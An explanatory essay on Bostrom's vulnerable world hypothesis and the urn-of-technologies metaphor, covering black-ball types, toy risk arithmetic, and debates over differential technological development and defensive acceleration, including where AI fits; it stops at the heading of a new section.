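# The urn of technologies and whether the order of discovery can be steered

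## The urn metaphor and the vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technique. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom defines as a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". He attributes its absence so far to luck rather than technology policy.

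Nobody can put a ball back in the urn after drawing it. Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent", and even if people forget a technique, somebody can rediscover it. He uses "technology" broadly, so the balls include scientific ideas, forms of organization and ideologies as well as machines.

One of the balls might be fatal, which raises the question of whether people should try to draw some balls before others. The urn metaphor as just described needs some changes before that question is worth asking, and Bostrom makes most of them himself.

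### A bomb from glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom's main example of a black ball is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". It starts from real events. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

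In this version, Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret. But he can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Meanwhile physics advances, and before long any inventive student could work it out. So Szilard goes to Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and together they convince President Roosevelt of the danger. Suppose Roosevelt then manages to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, without being able to explain the ban in public. Physicists who have lost their field try to guess the secret, and some of them guess right, while a disgruntled employee leaks it. Even if nobody in the United States leaks it, physicists abroad make the discovery independently.

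After a few cities have been destroyed, the government could try to restrict the ingredients. Banning metal would be hopeless because civilization depends on it. The government could stop glass production and confiscate window panes, but bits of glass would still be scattered across the landscape, and some people would hide their batteries. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under a system of informers, police raids and on-the-spot execution for possession. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb from the ruins. The knowledge of how to build one survives, and people can use it again once they relearn how to make sheet glass.

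It was luck that a bomb turned out to be hard to build, since nobody in 1933 knew how hard it would be and no policy made it so. In the story, secrecy, research bans and control of materials all sound like reasonable precautions, but they fail because they come after the ball has been drawn. The story shows that people acting in good faith and with normal caution could draw a ball from the urn and have no way to recover, but it is not evidence that such a technology exists.

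The scenario is less physically silly than one might expect. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost on the order of $50,000 as wholesale electricity. A large modern warhead costs even less per kilotonne, about $8,000. The expense of building a bomb therefore comes from something other than energy, and it isn't obvious in advance that this other part had to be expensive. Nielsen also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

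### The hypothesis, exactly

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is conditional. If people keep developing technology, they will sooner or later gain capabilities that are extremely likely to bring about civilization's devastation, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is his name for today's world order, and it has three features:

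- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
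- Diverse motivations. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15% is roughly 1.2 billion deaths. He notes that a 15% death toll is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza as a share of population, and that the Great Depression cut world GDP by 15% at most.

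This bar is well below the one for an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom chose the lower bar because he wants to know whether staying in the semi-anarchic condition would be bad enough to justify drastic changes such as mass surveillance or world government, and a catastrophe well short of extinction might be enough. The lower bar fits the metaphor less well, because a black ball "destroys" a civilization, while a world that has lost 15% of its people might well rebuild. Bostrom stipulated the numbers, and other writers use none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines civilizational collapse as a large and persistent loss of the capacities that sustain global civilization, and leaves it to the investigator to specify which functions matter and what would count as restoring them.

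### Four kinds of black ball

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that members of the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it, as two nuclear powers would if whichever struck first could disarm the other.
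- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to devastation, as it might if today's emissions were going to warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who sensibly judged it worth using wreck civilization by accident, for instance with a physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter.

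For Type-1, ease and destructiveness trade off against each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom expects that civilization would end within a few years if the same group could, in the same time, make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

The early history of nuclear weapons offers a real case similar to a hidden risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it wouldn't. In 1954 American weapons scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo test would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would stay inert. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first. Nielsen (2026) opens *Which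 Future?*, a talk on the risks of transformative technology, with the Castle Bravo accident, which exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

Type-0 doesn't fit well with the rest of the theory. Bostrom stipulates that in a true Type-0 case the people in charge would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they believe the benefits outweigh the costs. Leaving the semi-anarchic condition therefore wouldn't save them, so the "unless" clause of the hypothesis doesn't apply. For the other types, whether a ball is black depends on the society that draws it as well as on the technology.

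Bostrom's paper treats artificial intelligence mostly as a Type-2a case. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can; superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Bostrom suggests that in a race to build superintelligence, a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless competitor. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, instead emphasizes the raw power that superintelligence would confer and how far it would lower the barriers to making other dangerous technologies. On that account, AI might itself be a black ball, and it would also help people find Type-1 black balls.

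### Is there a black ball?

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but says that nobody has good reason, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic condition. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. He says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and complains that many technology enthusiasts take it as obvious and never argue for it.

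In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post responding to Bostrom's draft, the economist Robin Hanson questions the common claim that guns, germs, planes and computer hacking are making small groups steadily more destructive. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms. He quotes the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rises sharply until the hydrogen bomb, but a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

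This is decent evidence against a gradual slide into a Type-1 world, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one. In the "easy nukes" story, a chart of small-actor damage would have shown nothing unusual until the day someone built the first bomb. The chart also has no bearing on accidents or arms races between states. Hanson's second worry is that "bad cases make bad law": for every extreme and unlikely scenario that favors more governance, there may be another that favors less, and weighing them against each other is very hard.

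Another objection concerns how many people would want to use such a weapon. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes terrorists who want something, with whom a government can at least bargain, from cults that want destruction for its own sake, which are few and probably not very competent. The post also points out that terrible things already look fairly doable, yet they keep not happening. So either catastrophe is harder to cause than it seems, the people who want it are less able than feared, or existing prevention works better than people think.

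Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. How much their incompetence and small numbers protect us depends on how easy the weapon is to make. If it takes a skilled team and a year of secrecy, the protection is real and the past record is reassuring, but if someone can make it at home in an afternoon, there is hardly any protection.

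Then there is the view that physics just isn't like that. A commenter in a forum discussion of Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* argues that, outside biotechnology and maybe nanotechnology, no plausible physical technology could be what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin": a cheap, simple and hugely destructive procedure that is nearly impossible to govern. Even taken at face value, this concedes a lot, since biotechnology is where most people would look first. Nielsen also has a reply for the rest of physics. Picture a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and dunes of magnesium grains, each with a thin coat of inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to split carbon dioxide and take the oxygen, so a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the dunes alight, and the fire would feed itself across the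 planet. The inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and from then on anyone could do it. (Nielsen made only basic sanity checks of the chemistry, so the planet is an illustration and no more.)

Anything so easy would arguably have happened by chance already if it relied on processes that recur often in nature. But there are so many possible arrangements of matter that billions of years of accidents have produced almost none of them, and a chemist who understands the material doesn't search at random.

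None of this tests the hypothesis, which is about all future technologies. The only experiment that would bear on it directly is to invent a technology that could cause the disaster, and Nielsen notes that even this wouldn't show that the disaster had been close to inevitable. The objections do little to weaken Bostrom's modest position that confidence in a friendly world is unwarranted. But that position falls far short of establishing how probable the hypothesis is, and Bostrom himself says that the case for drastic remedies is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

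### The arithmetic of the plain urn

Suppose for now that black balls exist and that every draw is blind. If each draw has a chance p of being black, the chance of surviving n draws is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, the chance of survival is about 50% after 693 draws, 37% after 1,000 (0.999^1000), and 0.7% after 5,000.

The order of draws doesn't affect the chance of survival in this formula, because that chance is a product of identical factors. Order still wouldn't matter if each ball had its own chance of being fatal, as long as the civilization eventually drew them all, because the product of the separate survival chances is the same in every sequence. The only way to be safer is therefore to draw fewer balls. But Bostrom thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic, and that it would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently.

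The figure of 0.1% is just an example, and the clean record so far does surprisingly little to pin down the real one. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, tries to estimate it with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for predicting an event from its past frequency when nothing else is known. After n draws with no black ball, the rule puts the chance of at least one in the next m draws at m/(n + m + 1). The trouble is deciding what a draw is:

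| What counts as one draw | Chance of a black ball in the next century |
|---|---|
| A year, counting from the start of agriculture | 1% |
| A year, counting from about 1750 | 28% |
| One person living for one year, from 1750 | 62% |
| A billion dollars of world output, from 1750 | 90% |

The same spotless record yields estimates from 1% to 90%, so the record itself does little to determine the estimate. The estimate depends on how much inventing lies ahead compared with how much is behind, and the post reaches roughly the same conclusion. A commenter there objects that Laplace's rule makes the estimates too high because it gives no weight to the possibility that the urn has no black balls. The commenter also argues, in the opposite direction, that people who had drawn a fatal ball wouldn't be around to count it. Any surviving observer would therefore see a clean record, which makes it weaker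 evidence of safety than it looks. This second objection mostly fails if a black ball means devastation in Bostrom's sense, since that could leave 85% of humanity alive to record the event.

### The repaired urn

Bostrom changes the urn metaphor because a blind draw leaves no room for choosing what to draw. Differential technological development, his name for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, "doesn't really make sense" if the color of every ball is a complete surprise.

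He supposes that the balls have textures that correlate with their color, so a person can feel a ball before pulling it out and get some idea of its color. Without textures, no one would have any basis for preferring one ball to another. His real-world example is the use of lasers to enrich uranium. People can see before the technique is fully developed that it would make bomb material easier to produce, while making nuclear power only slightly cheaper.

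He ties some of the balls together with strings or elastic bands, so that pulling on one drags others along. For example, machines that synthesize DNA are useful in themselves, but they also bring certain biological weapons closer. A person can therefore affect whether a ball comes out without touching it. The strings also make restraint harder, because the ball someone wants to leave behind may be attached to several white ones.

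He makes the urn tubular, so some balls lie behind others and a society has to take out the near ones first. For example, no one would expect a society that still relies on flint axes to build jet planes. This limits how far anyone could rearrange the order of discovery, but it also gives some warning, because a ball deep in the tube can't come out right away.

Instead of a single careful hand, he imagines a crowd of prospectors reaching into the urn for "gold and glory, and citations". This change makes the order of discovery harder to steer, because a doubtful ball can come out even if most of the crowd is prudent. If 20 laboratories decide independently whether to go for it, and each has only a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Steering the order therefore requires some way of influencing the crowd as well as good judgment about the balls.

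These changes make choosing possible, though it still may not do any good. If colors were fixed and every ball came out sooner or later, a well-informed crowd could only delay the black one. For the sequence to affect whether civilization survives, a ball's color has to depend on which balls have already been drawn. Bostrom relies on this when he says that protective technologies should ideally arrive before the destructive ones they protect against, but he doesn't include it in the urn metaphor. Nielsen is more explicit that a technology's destructive power depends partly on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city that has fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building codes, and whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters.

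Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new weapon carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in each year that the world has no defense against it. If the weapon arrives 20 years before the defense, the chance of catastrophe during the gap is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. If the defense arrives first, there is no gap and so none of this risk. The same two balls come out of the urn in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from their order.

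The danger in that gap is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The standard example is the yearly chance of nuclear war while large arsenals exist. A transition risk, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a step risk, is one the world runs once, when it passes to a new condition, as with the arrival of superintelligence. Leaving a dangerous state sooner reduces the total state risk, but hurrying a transition does not reduce the transition risk, and may well raise it if the time would have been used to prepare.

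### Does the metaphor make disaster look inevitable?

A common complaint is that the urn metaphor assumes its conclusion, that anyone who keeps drawing long enough must draw the black ball. Bostrom does write that if there is a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it". The complaint is fair for the plain urn. If each draw has the same chance p > 0 of producing a black ball, the chance of avoiding one in n draws is (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

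But that result assumes p is fixed, and p can change in the repaired urn. Suppose the chance of a fatal draw starts at 0.1% and halves after every 100 draws because defenses and institutions keep improving. The chance of surviving an unlimited number of draws is then about 82%. People can keep inventing forever and probably survive if the danger per draw falls fast enough, but whether it does is an empirical question.

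The hypothesis doesn't predict doom either, since it is conditional on the world staying semi-anarchic, and Bostrom writes that it "does not imply that civilization is doomed". He also allows that some vulnerabilities could end, as the one in "easy nukes" would if somebody found an affordable way to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. But he does not promise that a good sequence will always be enough. For some technologies, a defense may be far harder to develop than the weapon, or destruction may keep the advantage however advanced the defenders become. In those cases, drawing the balls in a better order would only delay the danger.

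## The view that the order of discovery matters and can be changed

People who hold this view can accept nearly all of the urn model, even the claim that every reachable ball will eventually be drawn. They want a better order, in which the defense against a weapon is ready before the weapon. Differential technological development is the policy of trying to bring about that order. Many of its recent supporters put more hope in speeding up protective work than in slowing dangerous work.

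### From bans to timing

The idea is much older than the name. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces it to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who taught threatened cities to withstand sieges in the hope of making aggressive war impractical.

Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), after arguing that a ban probably won't stop a technology that is feasible and commercially valuable, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots (microscopic machines that copy themselves in the natural environment) could kill everyone. Bostrom concluded that people should work on what they can affect, which is how fast each technology develops and perhaps the order in which technologies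 arrive.

For nanotechnology, he wanted defenses in place before many independent powers had the means of attack. For biotechnology, he recommended promoting vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. He considered work neutral for security if it helps attack and defense equally, unless a responsible country does it and pulls ahead of its potential enemies. This exception is awkward to apply because most governments consider themselves responsible.

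Bostrom also argued for enforcing a delay if a laboratory had just built a general-purpose nanotechnology assembler and dangerous replicators were much easier to make than a defense against them. In his view, countries would then have to restrict assemblers until the defense was ready, and a coalition should be prepared, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused.

By the time of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was arguing mainly against fatalism. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Differential technological development* reproduces the main passages from the book's chapter 14. In them, a policymaker proposes cutting funding for a risky field, and researchers object that this is futile because someone will develop the technology anyway. Bostrom observes that researchers almost never make this argument when a government offers them more money, though it would apply just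 as well.

He suspects some self-serving bias, but he also gives a more respectable explanation. Suppose an invention brings a small benefit B to the country that sponsors it and a larger harm H to everyone. If somebody is going to build it regardless, each country will suffer H either way and may as well gain B. The reasoning holds for each country separately, but if they all follow it, they make the invention inevitable, as each had assumed it already was.

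In 2002, Bostrom wrote about slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies. In 2019, he wrote about slowing their "development", which includes earlier stages of research. He also widened the principle in 2019 from existential risks to devastation in general, and drew practical advice from it. He argued that people shouldn't work on laser enrichment of uranium, bioweapons, or ways for one person to alter the climate alone, and that they should think carefully before speeding up DNA synthesis machines. He also argued that they should boost mostly protective technologies, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks and of secret weapons programs.

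### If everything gets invented anyway

The technological completion conjecture is a precise form of the fatalist's premise. Bostrom's version, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If researchers neglect one route to a capability, they will reach it by another, or general progress will eventually make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

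The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular devices. Sandberg notes that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. That doesn't refute the conjecture, because a different machine may be able to do the same job.

It could still be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop some capability but never do it, even though research in general continues.

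If it is true, it settles which capabilities people will eventually have, but not when or in what order they will get them. Somebody who is certain to be given a parachute and pushed out of an airplane still cares which happens first. Bostrom says explicitly that research funding can bring some capabilities sooner, and that the results of obtaining them all may depend on the order. He adds that people who have a capability need not use it.

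"Eventually" can also mean a long time. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg remarks that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. The machine was therefore apparently within reach for more than a century and a half, and this delay is compatible with the completion conjecture. A much shorter delay in developing a dangerous technology could be enough to prepare a defense.

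The case for steering doesn't depend on the conjecture, though. If the conjecture is false, some dangerous capabilities might never arrive as long as no one pursues them, which would make slowing them down even more valuable.

### A shorter gap and a better-prepared world

Changing the timing can reduce risk in two ways, which depend on different assumptions. The first is to shorten or close the gap between threat and protection, as in the earlier example of the weapon and its defense. In a fuller example, again with invented numbers, a means of attack arrives in year 10 and the defense against it in year 25. Each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, and the defense then removes the risk. The chance of surviving the 15 unprotected years is 0.98^15, or about 74%.

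| What changes | Attack arrives | Defense arrives | Unprotected years | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 25 | 15 | 74% |
| Defense comes 5 years sooner | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 82% |
| Attack comes 5 years later | Year 15 | Year 25 | 10 | 82% |
| Both | Year 15 | Year 20 | 5 | 90% |
| Everything comes 10 years later | Year 20 | Year 35 | 15 | 74% |

Delaying the attack by five years and developing the defense five years earlier cuts the risk from 26% to 10%. In this example, delaying the attack by a year reduces the risk as much as developing the defense a year earlier, so people can work on whichever is easier. Nobody has to stop either technology permanently. The last row shows that delaying both equally doesn't reduce the risk if the yearly danger stays at 2%.

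Timing can also help by lowering the yearly danger. In the 2014 passages, Bostrom says that it matters when a technology is developed, by whom and in what context, which he calls its "circumstances of birth". A world with better institutions might handle the same weapon more safely, even without a technical defense. Suppose the yearly danger would be 1% instead of 2% if the attack arrived in year 20. The chance of surviving the same 15-year gap would then be 0.99^15, or 86%.

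If the world is instead becoming less able to cope, delay makes things worse. If the annual risk were 3%, the chance of surviving the gap would be only 63%. Bostrom makes this part of the argument conditional on civilization getting better over the long term at handling dangerous inventions. Closing the gap doesn't depend on that trend, but it does require somebody to know what the defense would be. A better-prepared world might help even when nobody has a particular defense in mind.

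### Why a modest push might be enough

This is useful only if the dates of discovery can change. Sandberg thinks they can because many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, so the order in which they arrive is largely an accident. Some take a long time to appear because nobody makes the effort. He sees no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after they began long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that ravaged the Americas after Europeans arrived. Some technologies depend on others, as telescopes depend on clear glass, but many sequences are still possible.

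Having many laboratories makes it more likely that one will do something dangerous, even if most are prudent. In the same way, having many funders makes it more likely that one will support protective work. If 20 funders each have an independent 5% chance of backing a neglected vaccine, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Sandberg calls the harmful version the unilateralist's curse and points out that it becomes a blessing when the project is beneficial. A single funder may be able to speed up a technology, although slowing one down takes near-unanimity.

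This seems to me the best argument for emphasizing the positive half of the policy, but it works only for projects that one funder can afford. That may include a vaccine candidate, but not ventilating every public building in the world.

Speeding up research is also politically easier than slowing it down. Researchers fight cuts to their field but are readily drawn to new money, perhaps too readily. Sandberg admits that this advantage disappears when people see the budget as fixed, because money for protective work then comes out of someone else's budget.

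### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Bostrom's principle doesn't specify what a funding agency should fund. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) tried to make it usable in ordinary research policy. They ask governments and funders to consider a whole portfolio of technologies, identify a specific risk, and look for ways to change the relative timing of the technologies that affect it. They distinguish technologies that increase the risk from three kinds that reduce it.

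A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. For example, permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting them in the 1960s, when its nuclear weapons were already in service. Sandberg reports that the armed forces resented the locks, took many years to adopt them properly, and may have set the codes to a string of zeros. He thinks people often have to build safety into a project from the start, because otherwise the design and the organization settle around doing without it.

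A defensive technology reduces the damage a risky technology can do without changing the risky technology itself. Large quantum computers would break much of the encryption that now protects communications, so cryptographers have been developing methods that should resist them. This is an especially clear case of developing the defense first, because the threat was clear years in advance and the new methods can be developed without a quantum computer. The defense has to come well before the computers, though, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them once a suitable computer exists.

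A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk. One example is solar power replacing fossil fuels, and Sandbrink and colleagues model the whole approach on low-emission technology. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings would reduce it to about 11% of its starting level (0.8^10). Governments that bought panels while they were still expensive helped make them cheap for everyone, so a temporary push had a lasting effect on which energy source people chose.

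The approach is practical only if people can anticipate or identify a technology's impact and can intervene in the relative timing of technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable", a modest claim that is probably right. How often people can tell protective from dangerous work in advance, and how past attempts have fared, are large separate questions. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the version published in a science policy journal, keeps the scheme and both conditions but changes the name. In a forum post, Sandbrink and colleagues mention "responsible innovation sequencing" as a leading alternative to the earlier name.

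Sandberg uses a more demanding test, from the science policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, to judge when a technical fix is likely to work. The technology should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and research should improve an existing standard technical core rather than have to invent one. Quantum-resistant encryption does well on all three. AI alignment, the attempt to build systems whose goals are compatible with human interests, does much worse, because researchers still disagree about how to tell whether they have succeeded. Sandberg nevertheless considers it a very clear case for the principle, since it could be disastrous if powerful AI arrived before a method of making it safe. I think he is right about the desirable order, and that the test gives a reason to doubt how easily money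 can bring it about.

His proposals for biotechnology are more concrete. Researchers could develop universal vaccines against whole classes of pathogens. Companies that sell DNA could do more to screen orders than compare them with a list of known pathogens, and engineers could give modified organisms a different genetic code so that they can't exchange genes with wild ones. Most of these would be worth having anyway, which helps when nobody is sure which threat will come first.

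### A preferred order of arrival

Bostrom's best-known proposal for the order of discovery is to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. In *Existential Risks*, he argues that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first nanoreplicators and an adequate defense, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. *Superintelligence* adds that a superintelligence could virtually eliminate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics.

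Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe when people face them without help. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the nanotechnology risk to 1%, the chance is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

This assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If developing it first means rushing it, its risk may rise, and above about 18% the preferred order no longer has an advantage. One can therefore want superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology and still want both to arrive later.

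Bostrom's position seems to have moved in that direction. In 2002, he wrote that getting superintelligence early was desirable. By 2014, he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of a later part of chapter 14. He had come to think the state risk of waiting was low compared with the transition risk of superintelligence.

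The same summary includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who thinks this may underrate the danger of waiting. Astronomers can detect around 10^22 stars but have found no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so some step between a star and a spacefaring civilization must be extremely hard. If that step lies in our future, it probably isn't an out-of-control superintelligence, which would presumably spread through space where others could see it. Dangers that come before superintelligence would then deserve more worry. But the hard step may well be behind us, for instance at the origin of life, in which case the argument is weak.

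Bostrom also wants some things to come before superintelligence. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he says that perhaps the most attractive route is an indirect one, in which people first enhance their own biological intelligence so that they are smarter when they face the harder problem of superintelligence.

### Technologies that come together

The strings in the repaired urn correspond to what Bostrom calls technology couplings, where developing one technology strongly tends to lead to another. A planner who wants A before B therefore has to ask whether work on A will also lead to B, perhaps before it produces A.

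His main example is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. Some people want emulations to arrive before other kinds of advanced AI because they think we know how human minds behave and that emulations would inherit human values. But long before anyone could copy a whole brain faithfully, work on emulation would probably teach researchers enough to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing a particular person. Such a system might neither behave in familiar ways nor have human values, so pushing for emulation could lead to a more dangerous technology first.

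*Superintelligence 27* summarizes Bostrom's argument that even if people developed emulations first, they might still face a second transition, to artificial superintelligence. That transition could be gentler, because many fast emulations would oversee it and the gap between them and the new AI would be smaller. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on total risk is unclear. He thinks promoting it makes more sense for people who doubt that unaided humans can learn to control AI, and less for those who worry about neuromorphic AI.

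I think couplings are a bigger practical problem for differential development than the completion conjecture. The conjecture doesn't fix when technologies arrive, but a coupling links the arrival dates of two technologies, so money spent on the protective one moves both dates. In the two-technology example, if a coupling brought the attack forward by as much as the defense, the gap would stay at 15 years and the chance of survival at 74%.

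### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, named the positive half of the policy "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He said the "d" could also stand for decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin is enthusiastic about technology and doesn't want a general slowdown, but he argues that technology's direction matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to the right direction.

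Buterin's list of things to accelerate includes physical protection, such as cleaner indoor air and early detection of pandemics, as well as secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He prefers defenses that work without a central authority deciding who the good people are. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wrote that there was a strong initial case for pursuing some technologies, including surveillance, "as vigorously as possible". Both think protective technologies should come first, but Buterin considers a powerful system of surveillance one of the dangers.

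In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin, the best-known advocate of speeding up defensive technology, accepted that this might not be enough if superintelligence was only a few years away. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, having the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a later post that builds on Buterin's idea, considers technologies that would work only while someone was using them for defense. Such technologies, if engineers could build them, would avoid much of the trouble with defensive tools that can also be used to attack.

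Other recent proposals would use AI to do the protective work first. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if a century of advances arrived within a decade. The last hundred years brought penicillin and the structure of DNA, but also the atomic bomb and biological weapons. If AI does most of the research in such a decade, the order of discovery will depend heavily on which problems people give it first. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, also writing for Forethought in 2025, therefore proposed speeding up certain uses of AI, including tools that improve judgment, help people coordinate, or reduce specific risks.

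This kind of steering could be easier than the old kind, because training a new generation of biologists takes many years, while a company can move its computers from one problem to another almost at once. The difficulty is again coupling, since a model that can find a flaw in a program for someone to repair can also find it for an attacker.

One answer is to stagger access. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model to organizations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, before making a model that capable generally available. Both sides use the same technology, so the defenders' only advantage is time. They benefit only if they fix the flaws in their software, and users install the fixes, before attackers have a comparable model.

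### Where a better order is not enough

Bostrom concedes that differential development can't by itself deal with a vulnerability that lasts. In the two-technology example, suppose that no defense ever arrives and the danger stays at 2% a year. If the attack becomes possible in year 10, the chance of surviving to year 110 is 13%. Delaying the attack by five years raises this to only 15%. When a defense was going to arrive, the same delay raised the chance of survival from 74% to 82%.

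It is hard to know in advance which technologies are like this. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds some grounds for optimism in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growing investment by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

A toy case, much simpler than their models, shows how this can happen. Attackers and defenders search independently, with equal success, for the 100 flaws in a program. The attackers can use any flaw they find that the defenders miss. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attackers can expect 9 usable ones. The number rises to 25 if each side finds half, then falls to about 1 if each finds 99%. A defender in this position wants to get through the middle stage quickly, and changing the order of discovery can help.

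Nuclear weapons may be different, because Bostrom thinks there may be no protective technology that could make nuclear explosions tolerable. If so, the world survives them only as long as they remain hard to build and states refrain from using them. He still sees some value in delaying such a danger, if only because many people would rather the disaster happened after they and their loved ones had died. But he looks to much stronger policing within countries and governance between them to remove it.

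## The view that technologies arrive when they are ready

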